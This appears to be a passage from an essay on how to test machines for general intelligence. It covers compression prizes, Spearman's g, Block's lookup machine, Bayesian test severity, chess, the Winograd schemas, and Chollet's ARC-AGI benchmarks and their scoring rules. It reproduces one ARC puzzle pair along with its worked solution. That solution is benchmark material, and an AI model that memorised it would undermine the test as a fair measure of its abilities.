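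Here *qa* is the question followed by the answer. If the program picks its answers with these probabilities, it will answer as people do, so no judge could tell the difference. A perfect compressor would therefore contain everything needed to pass the Turing test.

The contest also has a good defence against memorisation. An entrant could write a program that simply contained the whole file, but the rules count the length of the program as well. For a predictor *M* and a file *X*, the entrant has to make the following total as small as possible:

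$$L(M) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(X \mid M)}$$

The first term is the length of the program that contains the predictor, and the second is the length of the compressed file. Storing a fact in the program is worthwhile only if the fact saves more bits in the compressed file than it takes up in the program.

But Mahoney's argument is about a perfect predictor, and we don't know how far real programs are from perfect. Shannon estimated, from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text, that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. In 2007 a program compressed an earlier, smaller Wikipedia file to 1.319 bits per character, and Baldrson announced in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that compression was within 1% of "the threshold for artificial intelligence". The next winner passed that threshold in 2009, with 1.278, and the contest continued.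 Hutter would reply that 1.3 was only the top of Shannon's range, and that at 0.6 bits per character the present file would shrink to 75 megabytes. The record listed on the prize page, from September 2024, is about 111 megabytes, or 0.89 bits per character. He may be right that reaching 75 megabytes would require understanding, but people made much the same claim about 1.3 bits per character.

Winning programs also rely heavily on methods that have little to do with understanding. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) lists reordering the data, careful use of memory and very many different predictors. A program can save a great many bits on spelling, formatting and stock phrases without knowing anything about the subject of the text. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* considers the theory sound but finds that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, largely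 because the rule about program length excludes large models. A model that was a terabyte larger than its rival and saved 0.01 bits per byte would need to compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size.

Work outside the contest has shown that Hutter was right that getting better at prediction could produce much broader abilities. Developers first train large language models to predict the next piece of a text, and the resulting models can also write programs and answer questions. *Know Your Limits* (2025) calls these models by far the most effective compressors of language today, and *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites measurements in which models' compression rates rose almost in line with their performance on other tasks.

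But those measurements compared language models only with one another. The program that holds the Hutter Prize record is also an excellent compressor, and nobody has shown that it can do anything else. A good compression score is therefore evidence of broader ability in a language model but not in a specialised compressor, and we know this only because people tested language models on other tasks.

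### One test standing in for many

Psychologists routinely learn something about a person's general ability from a single test. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, want a reliable intelligence test that works for both people and machines.

The case for such a test goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared pupils' rankings in different school subjects and in a test of how well they could tell musical notes apart. He calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.83 between Classics and French and 0.66 even between Classics and musical pitch, and every other correlation in the table was positive. Researchers have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since.

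Spearman explained it by supposing that a common factor, which he called *g*, contributes to every test, along with something specific to that test. If we put all scores on the same scale, a person's score on test *i* is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

where *e* is the specific part and λ, the test's *g loading*, is the correlation between the test and g. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56.

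In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman concluded that two tests with equally high loadings on g, the general factor, measure it equally well, whatever the tests are about. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". A vocabulary test and a puzzle about shapes can both measure g, so a narrow task can provide evidence about abilities that it doesn't directly test.

The usual example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John Raven published in 1938. Each item is a grid of patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker chooses the piece that completes it. Some psychologists came to regard the test as an almost pure measure of g, but Gilles Gignac concluded in *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015) that it was not a particularly remarkable one. In three large samples, g accounted for about half of the variation in scores (a loading of about 0.7). Roughly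 another tenth reflected a narrower ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and about a quarter was specific to Raven's.

A loading of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups but leaves a lot of doubt about an individual. If someone scores two standard deviations above average on Raven's, in about the top 2%, and scores follow a bell curve, our best guess is that the person's g is 1.4 standard deviations above average. But the 95% range runs from average to about the top one in 400. Four tests with the same loading would give a much better estimate, because their specific parts would tend to cancel out. Their combined score would correlate with g at about 0.89. So Spearman's own model supports giving people several tests, although a single test still provides some evidence.

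Spearman's correlations support much weaker conclusions about machines. They describe how people differ from one another, and people have brains built on the same plan, have broadly similar childhoods, and were not designed to do well on Raven's. In people, remembering a long string of digits correlates with other mental abilities, but a voice recorder can repeat more digits than anyone and can do nothing else on the test. So a loading found in people, like the imagined link between chess and planning, is weak evidence about a new kind of test-taker.

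The link can weaken even in people if they prepare for the test. Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found in *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (2007) that when people improved their scores by retaking IQ tests, the gains did not reflect g. Developers can give a machine far more practice than that. Machines that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others, but Spearman's results from pupils don't show how far to trust that pattern in machines.

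The g factor also differs from general intelligence in the sense of being able to do, or learn to do, many kinds of task. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no g factor, because there would be no differences for it to explain, but everyone could still be extremely intelligent.

### Feats that seem out of reach

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the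 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof avoids several problems with other tests of general intelligence. Claude could not have memorised the answer, since nobody had one. A computer checked the reasoning, so slang could not have swayed a human judge. The best mathematicians had failed for more than a century and a half, so there was evidently no easy, well-known trick. Someone who holds this view can reasonably ask what a system that can do this would have to lack to fall short of general intelligence.

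Alpöge's part makes the question harder to answer. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude clearly did a great deal of extraordinary mathematics. But choosing an approach is one of the most general things a mathematician does, and Alpöge did at least some of it, so the proof shows what the two of them could do together.

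Mathematicians had met a much simpler version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. The question had been open for over a century, and they relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Nobody inferred that the computer was intelligent, because everyone knew how Appel and Haken had divided the work with it. The comparison shows that we can't judge what a machine had to be able to do by how famous the problem was. It doesn't show that Claude lacked intelligence, because Claude did far more than check cases.

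Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that the practice harms mathematics, but their point about understanding is also relevant to the argument from difficulty. When a person solves a great problem, we can usually assume that they understand the subject, can explain it to others and will have ideas about related questions, whereas a machine-checked proof guarantees only that the theorem is true.

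Success on a very hard test can also be weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seems. By Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier a generally intelligent system is to succeed than a narrow one, and both chances may be tiny. Almost every generally intelligent being we know of would fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example. Suppose an observer initially gives a system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and thinks that one in 1,000 generally intelligent systems could find the proof. If one in 100,000 other systems could find it too, success raises the 10% to about 92%. If one in 2,000 could, perhaps because a system can become superb at formal mathematics and little else, success raises it only to about 18%. We can't tell from the problem's difficulty which of these is closer to the truth.

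Many people will feel that 18% is far too low for Claude, and they may be right. But they already know that Claude can hold a conversation, write software and summarise a contract. They would probably be much less inclined to call a program generally intelligent if it had found the same proof but could read and write only Lean.

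## The view that no single task is enough

The opposite view is that whatever task we choose, a system might pass it without general intelligence, so passing a single task can't demonstrate that the system has it. Anyone who would hesitate to call a program generally intelligent because it could read and write only Lean already has some sympathy with this view.

### Affirming the consequent

A system that passes a test isn't necessarily generally intelligent, even if any generally intelligent system would pass it. People often infer general intelligence from such a result, but this treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one, a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. Similarly, wet grass doesn't prove that it has rained, because there might be a sprinkler.

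In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) bases much of his case against benchmarks on this fallacy. One of his examples is a puzzle about a chequerboard. If we cut off two diagonally opposite corner squares, 62 squares remain. Can we cover them with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares?

Suppose a program must determine whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. It could try every possible arrangement and report that none works. Or it could use the fact that every domino covers one black square and one red one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover the board. Both methods correctly give the answer "no", so we can't tell from the answer which one the program used. But a program that uses the colour argument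 can immediately answer the same question about a much larger board, while one that tries every arrangement has to start its search again.

Roitblat goes too far in concluding that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring that general intelligence caused a correct answer. The fallacy means only that the conclusion isn't certain, which is true of almost anything we infer from observation. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash also reasons from an effect to a cause, and this is sensible if few other illnesses produce that rash. Similarly, we can often design a test so that few other causes could produce a pass. For example, if the board were too large for any computer to try every arrangement, a program that explained why the dominoes wouldn't fit would have to have found some better method.

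### A machine with stored replies

The best-known argument that a machine could pass a test without any intelligence comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a Turing test that lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers go through all of them and write a sensible reply to everything the judge might say at each point, perhaps the reply that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores these replies in a branching tree. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply stored there.

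This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games would be brilliant, but we would stop admiring the player once we learned the method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

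Block considers the objection that nobody could build such a machine. If each of 100 sentences in a conversation could be any of 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his target was a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and one possible counterexample refutes a definition.

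The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts this but thinks that it doesn't matter much when we test real machines. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, worked out how long a memorising machine could last. A conversation that carries *n* bits of information is one of about 2ⁿ possible conversations, and the machine needs a stored reply for each. A machine with *S* bits of storage can therefore keep going only for about

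$$n = \log_2 S$$

bits. Shieber estimated that the whole accessible universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which gives an *n* of about 660. At roughly one bit per character, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if he had underestimated the storage by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the machine would run out of replies after about 800 words.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounted for the time signals need to cross such a huge memory, which reduced the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

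These calculations rule out a machine that only looks up replies, but they don't rule out every unintelligent method. Block suggested combining a smaller set of stored replies with conversational tricks like ELIZA's, and aiming only to match an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. We don't know how well this would work, but ELIZA's tricks alone fooled some of Jones and Bergen's judges.

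Block extends his argument to a robot with a stored response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds. That robot would pass every test of behaviour, so if its mere possibility discredits one test, it discredits a thousand just as much. People who think that one task is too few but many might be enough therefore need a different argument, about what narrow systems can do in practice.

### How much a pass is worth

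What narrow systems can do in practice determines the false positive rate in Bayes' rule, which is easier to use here in terms of odds. If G again means "the system is generally intelligent", then

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

In words, we multiply the odds we started with by how many times likelier a general system is to pass than a narrow one.

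Suppose we give a system a 5% chance of being general, which is odds of 1 to 19, and expect 90% of general systems but only 1% of narrow ones to pass the test. A pass multiplies the odds by 90, raising them to 90 to 19, a probability of about 83%. Now suppose developers have been training their systems for this test, and half of narrow systems pass. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the probability rises from 5% to about 9%.

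The essay *The flawed Turing test* describes a machine built to track rats across a city. If nobody had ever heard of the Turing test and this machine passed it, we would have good reason to think the machine intelligent. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, so the first machines to pass are likely to be ones designed for it, and their success is much weaker evidence of intelligence.

Developers of language models know about the popular benchmarks, and their models may have been trained on the questions. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but only 26% of the newly generated ones. He connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

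A failure can be uninformative too. Suppose a test's format is so unsuitable that only 20% of general systems and 1% of narrow ones would pass. Nearly every system fails, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is general only from 5% to about 4%. The table compares the three invented cases, all starting from 5%.

| Test | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance of being general after a pass | Chance after a failure |
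|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trained for it | 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Developers trained for it | 90% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Unsuitable format | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4% |

A pass in the unsuitable format is still impressive, like a fish that does get up the tree.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim *severe* if the claim would very probably have failed the test had it been false. She thinks that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test was severe. A test that 99% of narrow systems fail is a severe test of the claim that a system is general, but a test that half of them pass is not. Mayo doesn't think scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she wouldn't use the initial 5%. This makes her idea helpful when people disagree about that number, because someone who starts at 1% and someone who starts at 50% can still agree on whether a test was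 severe, even though they will draw different conclusions from a pass.

Asking more questions makes a test more severe by ruling out luck. Suppose we draw *k* questions at random from all the questions anyone could ask, and a system passes if it answers more than 75% of them sensibly. Shieber shows that a system able to answer fewer than half of all possible questions has a chance of passing below

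$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about one in 500 for 100 questions and one in 270,000 for 200. But real tests don't draw on all possible questions. If every question on a test has the same shortcut, a system that has found it can answer all of them, just as Clever Hans could have gone on to do any number of sums.

### Chess

Experts have often underestimated how easily a narrow system could pass a test. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was reasonable, because a game of chess can continue in far more ways than any computer could examine. A program would therefore have to choose which moves were worth considering, as human players do.

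In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996, although it lost the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, but now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but had concluded that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

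When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, it could examine about 200 million positions a second, and it used a formula to judge how good each one was. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that no machine could examine every continuation, but examining a tiny fraction of them very fast was enough to win. Roitblat adds that people had already done the hardest part of the work when they thought of representing chess as a tree of moves and replies, which the computer only had to search.

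Fodor sees chess, Go and much of language processing as examples of the many tasks that people need intelligence to do but machines have managed without general abilities. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which tasks these will be, and he thinks this is a reason to distrust new claims that a benchmark requires deep understanding.

### The Winograd schemas

Chess was an odd test in one way, because most intelligent people play it badly. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing whether a machine could work out what a pronoun refers to, which nearly everybody does without noticing. He called the test the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972. In Levesque's best-known sentence, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. "It" must be the trophy, but if we change "large" to "small", "it"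 becomes the suitcase. Most of us would say we know this because we understand how things fit into containers.

Levesque designed the test to block shortcuts. Every sentence has a twin that differs by a word or two and has the opposite answer, and the tester picks one of the pair at random. A program that always chooses the nearest noun, for example, will be right about half the time. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going fast would be unsuitable, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

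*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom had helped create the challenge, describes what happened next. People get about 95% of the sentences right. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems, hardly better than guessing. The first program to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Kocijan's program reached 72.5% in May 2019, and by November another group's program had reached 90.1%.

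The successful programs were language models trained on huge amounts of ordinary text. Developers then trained many of them further on sentences like those in the test. Some of the test sentences were also easier than Levesque had intended. Researchers found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 in the standard set. In one, Joe has sold his house, bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. A Google search in 2021 showed 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". When another group changed the scoring and the training to remove such advantages, the models' performance fell significantly.

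Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had never been a good substitute for testing common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, machines would need it too.

Several people had warned the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge that it might not test understanding. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Ernest Davis, one of the creators, that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his program.

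The doubters were right that a program could pass this test without much common sense. But the models that solved the Winograd schemas were early relatives of the ones that now write software and prove theorems, whereas Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside games like chess. In hindsight, solving the schemas probably was progress towards reliable common sense, although Kocijan and colleagues wrote that this was not guaranteed. Someone who concluded from the 2019 results that training on large amounts of text was promising would have been right, even though the models of the time were far from generally intelligent.

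### Benchmarks with general names

In 2018 other researchers had included some Winograd sentences in a larger benchmark called GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues objected to this sort of name in their 2021 paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. According to Reynolds's summary, they argue that broad claims about benchmarks routinely go beyond the particular tasks used to build them. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms of assorted objects, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

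People sometimes combine a benchmark result with further studies to support a broad claim. Reynolds's argument that a chain of sound steps isn't always sound applies here, and the paper gives an example from law. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant documents in front of it. Another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a product built on a model of this kind. Together, these findings don't establish that the memos are almost always sound once a lawyer has checked them.

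But suppose the product overlooks a crucial case in 20% of its searches. The lawyers check only the citations in the memo, so they don't notice the missing case. One memo in five then has a serious defect, even though both studies are correct. The first study never required the model to search, and the second counted only invented citations. Something like this has happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools searched reliable databases, but researchers who tested tools from two of the companies found that both gave false information on more than 17% of queries.

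Reynolds thinks researchers can fill such gaps by testing the missing step. Here, they could list the important cases in advance and count how many the finished memos leave out. A claim about planning that rests on puzzle scores needs the same kind of direct test.

### Moving the goalposts

A serious objection to this doubt is that if people decide every test was inadequate as soon as a machine passes it, no result could ever prove them wrong. Béchard quotes a friend who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Béchard also notes that people had treated chess as a stand-in for thinking, but lost interest in it as a sign of intelligence once Deep Blue had won. Even Hofstadter, who changed his mind about chess, has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines catch up, to keep humans special.

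Bayes' rule supports part of this complaint. Before a test, our probability that a system is general has to equal the average of the probabilities we would have after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is:

$$P(G) = P(G \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(G \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})$$

If a failure would have lowered our estimate, a pass must therefore raise it. Someone who said in 2016 that machines lacked common sense because they failed the Winograd schemas couldn't consistently say in 2019 that passing them meant nothing. They could say it meant very little, because a pass needn't raise the estimate as much as a failure would lower it. In the table, when developers have trained for the test, a failure cuts the 5% estimate to a fifth of its value, while a pass less than doubles it.

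As with the cleaner wrasse and the mirror test, a surprising pass can also be a good reason to trust the test less, especially if we know how the machine did it. Hofstadter had such a reason to trust chess less as a test in 1996, because Deep Blue's engineers could explain how it chose its moves. Researchers who found word associations in the Winograd sentences had a specific reason too. But if the only reason for saying that a task doesn't require intelligence is that a machine has done it, the complaint about moving goalposts is fair.

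Doubters can best answer the complaint by saying, before the results come in, what result would change their minds. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier put a similar question to the creators of the Winograd schema test at a conference in 2012. After a talk about the schemas, he asked whether they would be convinced that a system was intelligent if it succeeded at this and nothing else.

A doubter, like anyone who calls a model "just Clever Hans", should name the shortcut they suspect and a change to the test that would remove it. They should also say what score on the changed test would refute their suspicion, and what they would then accept about the system. Reynolds similarly asks evaluators to write down, before they look at their final results, what would support their claim, what would defeat it and what would leave the question open.

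Someone might suspect that GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 only because all the games take place on the same kind of grid. They could predict that it will score below 20% on new games that have no grid and that people find equally easy. If Astra did about as well as people, the doubter should give up this explanation and accept that Astra can learn more than one kind of unfamiliar game. They could still decline to call it generally intelligent and ask for evidence from quite different tasks, as long as they had said beforehand which tasks and what scores would be enough.

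Roitblat wrote in 2025 that the AI models of the time could not solve problems that require a new insight and have no known answer, and that a general intelligence would need to be able to. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is strong evidence that newer models can solve such problems, even allowing for Alpöge's guidance. People who doubted that AI was generally intelligent mainly for this reason now have less reason to doubt it.

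## The view that a test should measure learning on unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet agrees with the doubters that a machine can become very good at a task without general intelligence. He thinks testing can still work, but that most tests measure the wrong thing because they record what a system can already do and not how it gained that ability.

### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains that we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess because nobody is born knowing the game. A strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess could have learned many other things instead. We can't assume this about a machine. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range of tasks.

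Chollet says developers can "buy" skill by building knowledge into a system or by supplying more training data. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program will get the puzzle right, but only the engineer has shown intelligence. For the second method, Chollet imagines a program that plays a video game by finding the most similar situation in its records and repeating the stored response. With enough records it could play as well as anyone, though it would be only slightly more sophisticated than Block's machine with stored replies.

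His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the team video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can often play a new character well on the first attempt.

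### The definition as a formula

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skill. In simplified form, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of} \left[ \text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

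- *Skill* is how well the system performs once it has finished learning. To compare systems, Chollet fixes a level that counts as good enough.
- *Priors* are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, as a fraction of the shortest program that could do the task well enough. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the system's initial knowledge would save us 100 of them, its priors are 0.1.
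- *Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning. It uses the same scale as priors.
- *Generalization difficulty* runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system would still lack if we gave it the simplest method that works on the practice examples.
- *Value* is how much we care about the task. Chollet would count only tasks that matter to people, because he thinks that no intelligence, including ours, is good at every possible task.

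Suppose Ana and Ben learn an unfamiliar card game and reach the same standard. Both start with priors of 0.1 from other card games, and each round of practice offers 0.04 of what a good strategy requires. Ana needs 10 rounds, so her experience is 0.4. Ben needs 100, and he takes in so little each time that nearly everything in a round is still new to him, so his experience is about 4. If the generalization difficulty is 0.5, and we set skill and value to 1, their scores are

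$$\text{Ana: } \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.4} = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 4} \approx 0.12$$

Ana and Ben would get the same mark on a test of skill, but Ana scores about eight times as high as Ben on Chollet's measure. A program with a complete strategy built in would score zero, because its generalization difficulty would be zero.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet uses the formula mainly to guide fair comparisons. He recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, on tasks they can all learn, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach a given standard.

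### A puzzle from the first version

Chollet tried to follow his own advice in the test now called ARC-AGI-1, which he introduced in 2019. It had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept secret. They resemble Raven's matrices, but the solver has to construct the answer instead of choosing it from a list. To compare people and machines more fairly, he tried to make the puzzles depend only on what some psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, along with a basic grasp of small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things.

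Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is one pair from a puzzle in *arc agi mini docs geom only*, a dataset of such problems, with X for a coloured cell and a dot for an empty one:

```
X X .         X X . X X . . . .
X . .         X . . X . . . . .
. X X   -->   . X X . X X . . .
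              X X . . . . . . .
              X . . . . . . . .
              . X X . . . . . .
              . . . X X . X X .
              . . . X . . X . .
              . . . . X X . X X
```

The large grid consists of nine blocks, each the size of the small grid. Five of them contain a copy of the small grid, in the same positions as its five coloured cells. This pair alone doesn't show whether copies always go in those five places or depend on which cells are coloured. In another pair, the small grid has only three coloured cells, in the two top corners and the middle of the bottom row, and the copies go there instead. So the rule is to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the whole small grid.

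The new grid has a full top row, an empty middle row, and a bottom row with only its left cell empty. The answer therefore has three copies across the top, one at the bottom middle, and one at the bottom right. The solver has to get all 81 cells right, and can't tell from the new grid that the answer should have 81.

A developer who wrote this rule into a program would gain almost nothing on the next puzzle, which has a different rule. There are also far too few examples of each rule to train a system on it in the usual way. Chollet hoped that this would make it very hard to do well on the secret puzzles through hand-written rules or large amounts of training data.

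### What the second version changed

The first version was easier to exploit than he had hoped. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that the entries to a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the secret puzzles, mostly by trying enormous numbers of possible programs. Four competitions had used the same 100 secret puzzles and given entrants roughly 10,000 scores on them, which entrants could have used to tune their programs without seeing the puzzles. The designers also had little evidence of how well people did on the secret set, since they had tested only two people on it.

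ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder to find by blind search. Many puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one.

This time the designers tested 407 people. They kept a puzzle in the test sets only if at least two people had solved it. Participants correctly completed 66% of the answer grids they attempted. How well they did had no clear relationship to their occupation or their experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles, which fits the designers' aim of testing reasoning rather than specialist knowledge.

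### Games without instructions

The first two versions give the solver all the information at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find it by acting. Apart from the screen, the model gets only a short message telling it that it is playing a game and should try to win. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games should require: exploring, working out how the game behaves, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it.

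The test has 135 games, 25 of them public. The first level of each game introduces the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on some introductory levels. They also made the unpublished games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. They believed that developers, deliberately or not, had trained earlier models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling the published ones.

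ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public (458 according to its later account) on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten had finished every level.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the result as "Humans score 100%". This is true only in the sense that some people can finish each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Overall, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded, and the public games were the easier ones. A machine that finished 60% of them would therefore be well short of a perfect score but ahead of the typical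 participant.

### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count only the levels that a player finishes. It also uses the number of moves as a measure of how much experience the player needed. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the machine takes *a*, the level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

*VISTA* (2026) gives this formula as the one used by the official scoring software. The equation in the technical report could be read as allowing 132%, but the report's text also gives a maximum of 115%. The baseline is the median number of moves among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players is even.

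Suppose the baseline is 100 moves. A machine that takes 200 scores 25%. One that takes 50 would score 400% without the cap, but gets 115%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a machine matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes 200 moves on the fourth and 50 on the fifth, and the baseline for both is 100, its score for the game is

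$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4(0.25) + 5(1.15)}{15} = 85\%$$

The fast fifth level makes up for only a quarter of what the machine lost on the fourth.

When the test came out, each level's score was capped at 100%, so a fast level couldn't make up for a slow one. The baseline was also stricter, because it came from the second-best player. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026 after finding that a lucky early choice could determine a level's baseline, and that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100% overall. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

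Squaring makes it harder to score well by trying everything, because a machine that takes twice as many moves as people gets a quarter of the marks instead of half. But momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that the scoring guarantees people a high mark, marks down anything slower and hides anything faster. Much of this is right. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, and a machine that needs half as many moves as people on every level gets 100%, the same as one that only matches them. Hiding superhuman speed does little harm if we only want to know whether a machine has reached the human level. Leaving out the people who failed is more serious, because the "human level" then reflects only those who succeeded.

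The score also combines how much a machine solved with how efficiently it did so. A machine could get 50% by playing half the games perfectly and failing the others completely, or by finishing every game with about 41% more moves than the baseline. The difference matters because only the second machine can learn all the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a system that scored 59.4% on the public games. It finished 143 of the 183 levels and needed no more moves than the baseline on about two-thirds of those, neither of which can be worked out from the score alone.

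### What the makers say a pass means

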